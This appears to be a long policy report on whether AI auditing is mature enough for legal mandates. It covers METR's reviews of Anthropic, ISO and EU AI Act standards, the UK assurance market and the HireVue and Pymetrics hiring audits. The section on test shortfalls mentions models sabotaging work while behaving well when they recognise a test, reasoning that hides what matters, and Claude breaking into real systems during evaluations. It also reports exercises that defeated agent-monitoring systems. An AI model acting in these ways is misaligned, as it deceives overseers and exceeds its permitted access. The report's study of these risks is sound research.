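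The top two levels need much deeper and more continuous access, and they rely progressively less on trust. At the highest level, an auditor's opinion should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Nobody can yet provide such assurance, and METR's staff acknowledged in 2025 that their review methods would not withstand a developer determined to game them.

METR's October review fits the lowest level, since the reviewers worked from one document that Anthropic wrote. The November assessment had some features of the second level, because METR spent 11 weeks at the company and could compare interviews with data. But it covered only one question, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Six people with employee-like access might reach the second level across a wider range of questions, if Anthropic lets them choose what to look at.

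A grade describes how strong the evidence is, not whether the opinion is favourable. A company could get an unfavourable opinion with a high grade or a favourable one with a low grade, and customers might easily confuse the grade with the opinion. Transluce plans to address part of this problem by documenting its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard on minimum conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can see how much access it had when reaching its conclusions.

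### Where the tests fall short

Giving assessors more access does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Tests can miss abilities. A model may fail because the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time, and someone more skilled may later get it to succeed. Tests also become too easy. If one model solves 95% of a set of tasks and its successor solves 99%, the set cannot show whether the newer model is slightly or vastly more capable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the best task-based tests in Anthropic's August report on automated research had reached that point. METR has also warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

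Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that would sabotage its developer's work might behave perfectly in an artificial scenario, so a clean result could mean either that the model has good aims or that it recognised the test. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects how they behave. Anthropic's own risk report lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

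Embedded assessors have a partial answer, because they can examine what models did in ordinary work instead of relying on staged tests, and can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Reading the reasoning would not catch a model whose written reasoning leaves out what matters, which may be why Apollo is studying whether such reasoning would be detectable.

Outside tests can go wrong in more mundane ways. All four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude happened during evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The incidents show that Claude could break into real systems, and that assessors need competent security staff as well as good questions.

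The third problem is that developers can improve their models substantially before a review is published. METR's misalignment review covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July, but it appeared 97 days later, on 20 October. Four weeks before the review appeared, METR had published a summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 97 days as it previously had in about six months. Financial audits also describe the past, but the accounts they cover don't change during the audit.

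Testing every model just before release does not solve this either. METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before release, because developers use new models internally for months. A continuous presence inside the company helps, and so does auditing the procedures that apply to every model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. Such exercises can show that a safeguard fails but cannot prove that it will always work.

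### What is ready to audit

Auditors can now use documents, interviews and system records to check whether a developer followed its own policy, so the claim that methods are missing no longer holds for this kind of audit. The main obstacles are vague policies and companies that withhold access. A law can reduce both by specifying what a policy must contain and what an auditor may see. The result will be modest, since a company can faithfully follow a poor policy.

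Outside assessors can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and they can estimate trends in abilities if they state how uncertain they are. Zoe Lofgren's 2024 description of the available evaluations as significantly underdeveloped is therefore partly out of date. But a low score still cannot establish that an ability is absent, so legislators should be wary of any rule that treats a passed test as clearance.

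The prematurity claim still largely holds for judgements of safety. METR has some of the most experienced assessors in the field, but after reading Anthropic's internal argument they could offer only a best guess, not a confident assurance. SB 1047 would have required auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable, and they would still struggle to do that with much certainty. A law could still require them to publish their best judgement, the reasons for it and the evidence they were refused. METR's reviews gave the public this information while the science was still unsettled.

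## Standards, auditors and accreditation since 2022

Most companies that buy an AI audit know little about the auditor and need a way to judge its competence. Older professions provide one through published standards, professional bodies and accreditation. BSA told New York City in January 2023 that AI auditing had no agreed standards and no body governing its auditors. Nearly four years later, a company can get a certificate for how it manages AI, and an international standard covers the firms that issue such certificates. Auditors still have far less guidance for deciding whether a particular AI system works well enough.

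### What existed in January 2023 and in late 2026

| Institution | January 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rules for giving an assurance opinion | ISAE 3000, not specific to AI | The same standard, now also in use for audits of online platforms |
| Standard for how a company manages AI | In draft | ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023 |
| Standard for bodies that certify AI management | None | ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025 |
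| Standard for AI impact assessments | None | ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025 |
| European standards supporting the AI Act | A committee, but no formal request from the Commission | One recognised standard, with the rest in development |
| Credentials for individual AI auditors | ForHumanity's courses and certification schemes | Several more, including ones from IAPP and ISACA |
| Professional discipline for AI auditors | No dedicated body | A trade association that hopes to investigate its members; a Californian register due by December 2027 |
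| Accreditation for certifiers of AI management | None, because there was no standard to certify against | Available in the United States by October 2024; a British pilot under way in September 2025 |
| Size of the field | 189 organisations doing AI audits or related work, according to a 2022 study | Over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, according to a 2025 government report |

Only one standard in the table, ISAE 3000, was in use in January 2023, and it does not specify how accurate or fair an AI system should be. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework three days after BSA's letter to New York. The framework helps organisations think about risk, but as Axios pointed out a year later, it does not certify or validate AI products.

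The counts in the last row can't show how fast the field has grown, because the first is worldwide and the second covers a much wider range of services in one country.

The row on impact assessments matters because BSA recommends them as an alternative to outside audits. NTIA noted in *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability, that the international standard for impact assessments was still a draft that people outside the standards bodies could not easily read. BSA was therefore willing to have the law require impact assessments before their standard was ready, although it treated a missing standard as a reason not to require audits.

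### What a management certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published by the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is a company's policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keep records, check its own performance and correct the problems it finds.

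Auditors have a good reason to examine how an organization manages its AI instead of the technology itself. Faveri and colleagues explain that AI systems differ so much between industries that a common performance standard can be impractical. A bank and a hospital could not sensibly use the same accuracy test, but an auditor can ask both whether they test their systems and who reads the results.

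ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that do this auditing. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of every kind of management system. IEC (2025) says the new requirements support the bodies' "competence, consistency and reliability". BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes AI management certification as "a new certification market" whose staff need specific competence criteria. ISO (2025) published the standard 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so early certifiers worked without it.

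Under these standards, an accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS, examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the company's management system. The company examines its own AI, and the standards don't require any outsider to test it.

Suppose the vendor of a résumé-ranking tool applies for a certificate. The vendor's policy is to test each new version for differences between men and women, and to have a senior manager review any version with an impact ratio below 0.7. The latest version has a ratio of 0.75. The vendor also compares the tool's scores with how new employees performed a year later. Of the people the tool ranked in the top half, 52% were good employees, compared with 50% of those in the bottom half. The vendor records both results and releases the version.

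The certifier finds a written policy, dated tests and a named person in charge, and can properly issue the certificate, even though the tool falls below the usual 0.8 threshold and is barely better than chance at finding good employees. A careful certifier might ask why the vendor chose 0.7, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify a threshold. A rival with a fairer and more accurate tool could fail to get a certificate because it had never written down its procedures.

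A company with a certified management system might have an excellent procedure for investigating dangerous advice from its medical chatbot and still sell a chatbot that gives too much of it. The certificate also becomes less informative over time. It normally lasts three years, and auditors visit yearly, but a vendor could replace its model several times between visits.

A certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a vendor that never tests its tool or has nobody responsible for complaints should fail certification. Certification also leaves records that a later auditor could use to examine the tool itself. But a buyer who sees the words "certified" and "AI" together may wrongly assume that somebody has checked the product.

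More standards would close only part of this gap. In comments quoted by NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology said that a standard for bias audits might have to specify how far results may differ by race before a system counts as biased. Technical committees hesitate to make such choices, and NTIA concluded that laws or regulations have to set the limit. If so, a legislature may be waiting for a limit that committees do not intend to set.

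### The European standards

In May 2023, well before the AI Act became law, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, to write more detailed standards for high-risk AI systems, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

The request covers subjects including training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. The European Commission described how the work is divided in its reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman. JTC 21, a committee CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on drafts but do not write them. The Commission then decides whether to recognise each finished standard.

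The committee missed its April 2025 delivery deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the Commission had recognised one standard.

| Subject | Draft sent out for comment | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 30 October 2025 | July 2026; legal effect from 14 October 2026 |
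| Risk management (prEN 18228) | May 2026 | Still in development in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 7 May 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 28 May 2026 | Forecast for 30 May 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment more than eight months after its due date, according to its catalogue entry. The logging draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, was more than 15 months late, according to its own entry. The risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached the same stage that month. Even the finished standard covers an organisation's procedures. CEN-CENELEC expects it to help providers show that they comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith, who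 blogs about AI standards, explains that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, which is narrower than its everyday meaning.

The original deadline was optimistic. The Commission allowed 23 months, while NTIA estimated that an international standard of this kind usually takes roughly three years from proposal to publication. EN 18286 came out about 38 months after the request, which was very late by the Commission's timetable but about normal for a standard. The later standards will have taken longer.

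CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures in October 2025, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a draft to skip its final vote if it did well at the comment stage. Companies get a standard sooner this way, but the committee will deal with the comments on such a draft only in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

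The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026. It directs developers of these models to its Code of Practice, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that following the Code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a recognised standard does.

### How late standards postponed the law

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the EU adopted the change in July 2026, less than a month before the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two new dates:

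- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics. This is a delay of 16 months.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. These duties had been due in August 2027, so the delay is 12 months.

The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to the law's recitals, which set out the reasons for it, the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities together threatened to raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

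BSA and its allies had mostly used the prematurity argument against new laws, but here it led to a change in one already in force. The change delayed far more than outside audits, because most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance. They need to know what the law's general wording requires just as much as outside assessors do.

On the more favourable reading, the EU was being prudent. The AI Act requires, for example, that high-risk systems be appropriately accurate, but does not say how accurate a résumé-ranking tool must be. A vendor preparing for August 2026 would have had to guess, pay for tests and documents based on the guess, and perhaps redo the work when a standard appeared. Large companies can afford a wrong guess more easily than small ones. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have standards and guidelines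 before the duties began.

Critics saw the change as rewarding delay. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters, in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, that the Commission proposed it after pushback from large technology companies. In *The AI Omnibus*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch called the final law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". Ten months before the proposal, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) had described the bodies writing the standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. If companies can help write the standards and benefit when the standards are late, they have little reason to hurry.

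CEN and CENELEC answered such criticism by pointing to the number of small businesses, academics and civil society groups on the committee, which they called the widest participation in European AI standards work so far. Corporate Europe Observatory, another campaign group, took its complaint to the ombudsman. It asked for the names of the experts' employers, which the Commission said it did not have. On 25 November 2026 the ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

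That decision concerns how well the Commission supervised the process, so it doesn't settle whether companies slowed the committee down. They had the opportunity, through their influence over the drafts, and a motive in the prospect of postponement, but neither is evidence that they did. Some of the delay came from national governments, many of which failed to name their supervisory authorities on time. Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association for testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that assessment bodies could not be notified until those authorities existed.

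The strongest objection to the view that the postponement was prudent is that public authorities could have partly made up for the missing standards. The Commission could have written common specifications instead. The amending law lists both these specifications and guidance among the things that were late. The EU therefore postponed companies' duties partly because its own institutions and member states had not done their work.

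The Commission originally proposed that the duties start only once companies had the tools to comply, subject to a time limit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties would have begun six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The proposal also set latest start dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council rejected the condition and made these the fixed start dates. Under the Commission's plan, finishing the standards early would have brought the duties forward, so a company that disliked the duties would have gained from slow work. It now gains nothing from further delay, unless it expects the EU to postpone the duties again.

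The new dates are tight enough to make that worry reasonable. The Commission took about three months to recognise the quality management standard after its publication. If the logging standard is published on 30 May 2027, as forecast, and recognition takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the duties begin in December.

The postponement will also affect some products long after those dates. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling that system without further certification, unless its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a résumé-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements that a competitor launching a month later would face. The original law had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives vendors another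 16 months to qualify.

### Who does the auditing

Some of the best official figures on the supply of AI auditors come from the UK government's September 2025 roadmap. It values the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured by its contribution to the economy, and estimates that the market employed 12,500 people across 524 companies, or about 24 per company. But few of these employees work as independent auditors. The roadmap also estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms, so a count can vary threefold depending on which firms it includes.

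The number of firms is weak evidence of their quality, which the government called "unclear". It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Sales of such tools would increase the market's size without making AI more trustworthy.

Forecasts are even weaker evidence. According to the roadmap, the market could be worth £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, but that would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years from a small base. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade association techUK, describes investors asking for assurance evidence and insurers taking it into account. This is plausible, but techUK has an interest in presenting the market as healthy, and demand for some kind of evidence is not the same as demand for an independent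 audit.

Credentials for individuals appeared quickly. By May 2024, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offered a certificate in AI governance, and an international association of algorithmic auditors had launched one in auditing AI and algorithms. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, added an AI audit credential open to people who already hold an auditing qualification. Faveri and colleagues worried that organisations selling such certificates would compete by making them cheaper and quicker to earn. Auditors could then choose a lenient examiner, much as BSA warned that companies would choose lenient auditors.

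A credential also covers only part of the job. The British government cites research with the Alan Turing Institute that found every auditor needs to understand risks, law and the industry in question. People who test systems need deeper technical knowledge, while those who examine a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy. Audit firms mostly trained their own staff, because the available courses were expensive or were not practical enough. The government concluded there was no clear route into the profession.

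The large accounting firms bring established procedures and many trained auditors. In February 2024, Axios reported that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC saw AI auditing as a business opportunity. KPMG was developing a service to attest that data sets were accurate and followed certain standards. EY's global technology chief, Nicola Morini Bianzino, however, expected the work to look more like a bank's risk management than a certifying mark, "[b]ecause, honestly, I don't know technically how we would do that." This was an admission that the methods were missing, even though EY stood to earn money from such a mark.

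By late 2026, accountants had found a partial solution. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, announced a joint service with AIUC, which has its own certification for AI agents. According to Desai, the service combines SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 because it includes testing the product. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, calls the service a promising step but cautions that neither technical testers nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

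### Britain's plan

The British government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individual auditors.

Its reasons resemble BSA's but led to a different policy. Certifying an audit process, such as a particular bias test, could suggest "consensus where it does not exist" and make the test harder to improve later. Certification could also be slow. Cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average to be certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme. Firms can be accredited only if there are standards to judge them against, and those were few and narrow. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, identifies this as the main drawback of accreditation.

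Standards for auditors can be broader, because a code of ethics can forbid an auditor to hide a conflict of interest even if nobody agrees on how to measure bias. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which defines the skills that different security specialists need. Alongside this plan, UKAS has been developing a way to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

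The consortium due to write the code of ethics and skills framework was being formed by June 2026, with BCS, the professional body for computing, leading on professional standards. According to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, the first year's work should prepare for professional certification. The consortium will also work out what information auditors need from their clients. The government separately set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

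This plan addresses the field's immaturity instead of waiting for the field to mature on its own. However, it is not backed by an audit mandate, so if companies do not want to buy audits, even a well-designed qualification may attract few candidates.

### BSA's three gaps in late 2026

BSA named gaps in standards, professional conduct and resources, and the gap in standards has partly closed. PwC had told NTIA that without a generally accepted standard, the word "audit" did not convey how much work the auditor had done or how far to trust the result. Auditors now have such a standard for examining a company's AI management system, and certifiers have rules of their own. There is still no such standard for most questions about whether a system is accurate, fair or safe, although biometric testing is a partial exception. The European request lists the subjects on which one large regulator thought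 high-risk AI needed standards, so it can be used to judge whether the field's standards are "comprehensive". By that measure, they were far from comprehensive in October 2026, when there was one recognised standard.

As standards appeared, BSA moved from saying that there was no consensus to asking for comprehensive standards. Its position did not visibly change after ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, and a month later it listed the same three gaps in its letter on California's AB 1405.

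The change of wording is partly reasonable, because it would have been wrong to keep saying "no standards" after 2023, and "comprehensive" describes the remaining gap better. But "comprehensive" has no fixed meaning, so the demand could remain unmet however many standards are published. ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 do fit BSA's other description of what must come first, "consensus-based, international standards". A legislature could therefore claim to have met BSA's condition if it required only a certificate for AI management, but not if it required audits of the AI itself.

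Professional conduct has improved less, and BSA's claim still describes much of the market. The rules depend on who does the audit. Accountants answer to their own profession, and a certifier that wants to keep its accreditation must follow ISO/IEC 42006, but a consultancy that sells bias audits may answer only to its clients. California's register should eventually let one state remove bad auditors, and the British code of ethics may give honest auditors a standard to cite.

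Resources are the hardest to score because BSA never said how much would be sufficient. There are more trained people and firms than in 2023, and there is some public money. In 2025, British firms still reported trouble finding staff with the right mix of skills, and they often struggled to get information from the companies they audited. Existing certifiers can retrain their information security auditors to certify AI management. For tests of the most capable models, the research organisation GovAI's comment to NTIA that "only a few individuals and organizations" had the expertise is probably still closer to the truth.

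## Whether a weak audit is worse than none

Even a poor auditor may find some faults, so opponents of early mandates have to show that weak audits do more harm than good, or do too little good to justify their price. There is much less evidence about this than about the supply of standards and auditors.

### How an audit could do harm

The most obvious danger is false reassurance. Suppose employers are choosing among 100 hiring tools, 30 of them biased, and their own checks would catch 15 of the biased ones. A new law then requires an audit that catches only one biased tool in five. The auditors fail six tools and pass 94, of which 24 are biased. If employers keep checking as before, they catch 12 of those 24, and the total caught rises from 15 to 18. If they trust the audit and stop checking, the total falls to six. The audit does harm only if employers catch fewer than nine of the 24, which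 would mean their own checks had become more than a quarter less effective.

Whether a weak audit is worse than none therefore depends on how much checking people would do without it. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so an audit can't make them much less vigilant. But an employer's lawyers or a regulator might check less.

Even financial auditing, a mature profession, can give false reassurance. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes allegations against auditors, including one about a bank that failed weeks after a clean audit. Few people would conclude that banks should go without audits, so the possibility of false reassurance alone can't justify delaying mandatory AI audits.

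A company might also use a favourable audit as a legal defence. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in September 2026 that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The auditor Cathy O'Neil said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that companies' lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem the companies couldn't fix. Both concerns give companies a reason to prefer a superficial audit, which may protect them with less risk of producing evidence against them than a rigorous one. The law can reduce that incentive by preventing an audit from deciding a court case, as California's SB 813 does.

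Audits might also take money from better safeguards. To pay its auditor, a small vendor could cut its own tests or put off collecting more representative data. The US Chamber of Commerce's estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit makes this plausible, but it doesn't show what companies would otherwise have done with the money.

Finally, a poor early method could become the norm. In *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, Nonnecke (2024) warned that early audits could set "well-intended but inappropriate precedents". NIST has identified more than 50 types of bias, and correcting one may create another, so an audit of one type can leave serious problems unexamined. Manheim and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-3.5, which did not anticipate AutoGPT, a 2023 program that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. An older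 example comes from hiring, where software auditors in 2020 still relied on the four-fifths rule, the source of the usual 0.8 threshold, which American agencies published in 1978.

But legislators can't prevent this by waiting, because without a law, the companies that buy and sell audits decide how early audits are done. Mona Sloane, a researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Workplace AI vendors, employers rush to set bias auditing bar*, saw a race to set the standard "by way of doing it" before any government agency defined a hiring audit.

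### Two audits that no law required

In 2020, the American companies HireVue and Pymetrics each paid outsiders to audit the software they sold for assessing job candidates. HireVue's software scored recorded interviews and games on qualities such as communication and adaptability. O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, describes its audit for HireVue in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). Pymetrics inferred candidates' traits from how they played a set of games. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe the audit by their team at Northeastern University in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

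| | HireVue | Pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Documents and interviews about one use of its ready-made assessments | Documents, source code and representative data |
| Who paid | HireVue | Pymetrics, through a grant to the university, paid in advance |
| What the auditors left out | Assessments built for particular clients; their own tests of data or models; whether HireVue had made the promised fixes | Whether the games predict job performance; other definitions of fairness; other products |
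| What the public could see | An eight-page report, at first only after signing a legal agreement | A report with one section redacted, plus the contract and budget |

ORCAA mostly asked people how the software could fail them. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The interviews led to an analysis that found a real problem. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little usable speech, and this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue then let the algorithm score those answers, which closed the gap. ORCAA took HireVue's word that it had made this change, and did not report whether the change helped or hurt candidates' chances.

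Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern tested the software itself, without telling Pymetrics which tests they planned. They read the source code, confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and fed it manipulated data but failed to trick it into approving a biased model. They also found that the company's way of filling in missing game results affected demographic groups differently, but not enough to change the fairness results. They concluded that Pymetrics "passed this audit", with qualifications.

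The two companies also publicized their audits differently. In a January 2021 press release, HireVue quoted ORCAA's finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited case "representative". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". Liz O'Sullivan, then at the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that turning the audit into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that readers of the audit had to sign a legal agreement. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* reported that by April 2022 HireVue offered the full report for download.

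Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, defended the company by saying that ORCAA had asked to study a single case, that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access, and that the case overlapped substantially with what most candidates experienced. ORCAA confirmed in its report that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case, because auditors learn more from hard cases. HireVue therefore doesn't seem to have hidden the rest of its business from the auditors, but its press release still implied more than they had established.

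The Pymetrics audit shows that in 2020 outsiders could answer a narrow question about hiring software well, with the company's cooperation and without a mandate. This weakens the claim that methods were missing, at least for that question. The Pymetrics and HireVue audits also show that very different work could be called an "audit" when companies set the terms. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler suggests that under clear standards HireVue's might count only as a case study or review. Engler also notes that the more thorough audit came from academics who did not depend on audit fees. It is reasonable to suspect that this affected their work, but two cases cannot show that it did.

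Voluntary audits may also miss the worst software. HireVue already tested its assessments for unequal pass rates before ORCAA's audit, and Pymetrics had published some of its bias-testing code, so both had reason to expect a tolerable result. A vendor with a bad tool and cautious lawyers would probably not have hired an auditor. Passing an audit can even give a vendor a reason to support a law requiring audits. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that Frida Polli, the founder of Pymetrics, pointed to the Northeastern audit while praising New York's bias audit law.

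That law did more than copy the voluntary audits. Wilson and colleagues had not tested groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. When HireVue announced new audits under the city's proposed rules in 2023, it said they would cover those groups. A legal duty can therefore broaden an early method as well as fix it in place.

Even HireVue's limited audit was better than secrecy in one respect, because critics could compare the press release with the report. Engler contrasts this with Amazon, which discovered that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public. A Reuters reporter revealed the problem a few years later. ORCAA's report also lists each fix as completed, in progress or planned, so a later investigator would know what to ask for, such as the results of HireVue's study of accents. New York's published audits were similarly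 useful because researchers could find the errors in them.

### Critics who want stricter audits

Goodman and Trehu, who criticize audit-washing, share BSA's concern about missing standards. They argue that an audit without clear standards can falsely assure people that a company is obeying the law, and may even excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. But they want rules on who audits, what the auditor examines, why and how, and don't treat the lack of such rules as a reason to leave companies alone. Manheim and colleagues, in the published version of their paper, write that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing" and that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility. On this view, false assurance is an even worse problem with the company-run assessments that BSA prefers.

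The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, credits outside investigations with spurring campaigns against harmful AI. One example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software used in criminal sentencing. The institute adds that the resulting policy activity created business opportunities for a new audit industry. Unlike those investigations, a paid audit usually needs the company's permission.

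Engler's proposed rules would have excluded much of what HireVue bought. Auditors would examine a representative set of models, with unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and models. They would be paid before delivering results and would not assume that the company was acting in good faith. Engler also wants government oversight and legal liability for auditors. In 2021, Senator Ron Wyden was preparing a bill to make companies act on audit results. He agreed that auditing needed recognised benchmarks but said the stakes were "too high to wait for full academic consensus".

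If lobbying has removed the access rights and the oversight from a bill, these critics have reason, by their own argument, to think the remaining audit could do harm. They would then have to oppose the bill alongside companies that want no audits, or support it and hope to strengthen it later.

### How people read a certificate

Experiments give some support to the fear of false reassurance. In three studies reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and their stated willingness to use them. Seeing labelled systems also lowered their trust in unlabelled ones. A vendor that refused to buy a superficial audit could therefore lose customers to a competitor that bought one. Scharowski et al. surveyed 302 people for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023) and also concluded that labels could communicate trustworthiness.

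Other results are less clear. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, except that people who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the AI more. Participants wanted verification more than other kinds of assurance, but understood verification seals the least. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) likewise named responsible authorities and personal experience as the main sources of trust. The findings may conflict because labels raise trust only when a system does not already seem trustworthy, an explanation cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025).

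If the issuer's reputation matters this much, a mandate could make false reassurance worse by lending a government's credibility to a poor test. Printing the audit's limits prominently may not be enough to prevent this. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers randomly showed 2,610 people no label or one of three labels on an AI system that tended to flatter its users. The stronger warnings lowered trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect that size, about 57% of people who saw no label would trust the system more than the average person who saw the warning, where 50% would mean no effect. The warnings had little influence on how far people accepted the system's advice. Flattery is a different problem from an incomplete audit, but an employer could similarly read a caveat and rely on the tool anyway.

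Bad experiences might correct misplaced trust. A summary by OwnYourAI describes research in which people lost trust more sharply in an unreliable AI system if it had been certified. But users can correct their trust only if they notice the failures, and an employer seldom learns that its software rejected a good candidate.

Most of these studies concern ordinary users. They do not show how judges, regulators or corporate buyers react to an audit, and those reactions matter most to whether an audit becomes a legal shield or leads to the loss of other checks.

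The evidence on companies' behaviour is also incomplete, because none of it compares companies that had weak audits with similar companies that had none, as a test of whether a weak audit is worse would require. Vendors improved their software after "Gender Shades" named them publicly, while some New York employers withheld unfavourable audits. HireVue's best-known change was to stop analysing candidates' faces. News coverage in January 2021 linked this to the ORCAA audit, but HireVue had made the decision before the audit. TechTarget reports that the decision followed widespread criticism, while the company said that better language analysis had made the visual data unnecessary.

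### When a weak audit helps

A weak audit is most likely to help when few other people are checking the system and the auditor answers a narrow question in public. A yearly report on a hiring tool's selection rates, with its methods and missing data disclosed, can alert a regulator to a problem even if the auditor did a mediocre job. This works only if the company is required to publish bad results as well as good ones, and to keep the records so that someone more skilled can repeat the work.

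A weak audit is more likely to do harm when a respected authority reduces the result to a pass and others then take fewer precautions. For example, a regulator might clear an AI model for release because the model failed to complete a dangerous task in a test. Legal protection for companies that pass would increase the danger, as would an audit method that legislators could not easily revise.

Legislators control many of these conditions. They can require publication, set a date for reviewing the method and refuse to grant immunity, and none of these steps depends on a mature auditing profession. The risk of harm is therefore a better argument against particular clauses than against every early mandate. If legislators can't secure those protections, or if an audit would replace checks that already work better, waiting is the safer choice.

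## Whether mandates make auditing mature faster

A law that requires audits gives people a reason to become auditors, but it is hard to prove how much of a field's growth the law caused. No city has the same employers and vendors as New York but lacks a bias audit law, so there is no direct comparison. If audit firms multiplied after 2021, the cause might have been the law, a scandal about biased software, customers who wanted proof, or expected laws elsewhere.

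### The missing comparison

Suppose City A passes an audit law, City B doesn't, and each starts with five audit firms. Three years later, A has 20 firms and B has 12. A gained 15 firms and B gained seven, so a simple estimate of the law's effect is eight firms. That may be too low, because firms in B can sell audits to employers in A, so A's law may have caused some of B's growth. It may also be too high, because A's audit industry may already have been growing faster when the law passed. But firms may hire while a bill is still under debate, so a law can also cause growth before it passes.

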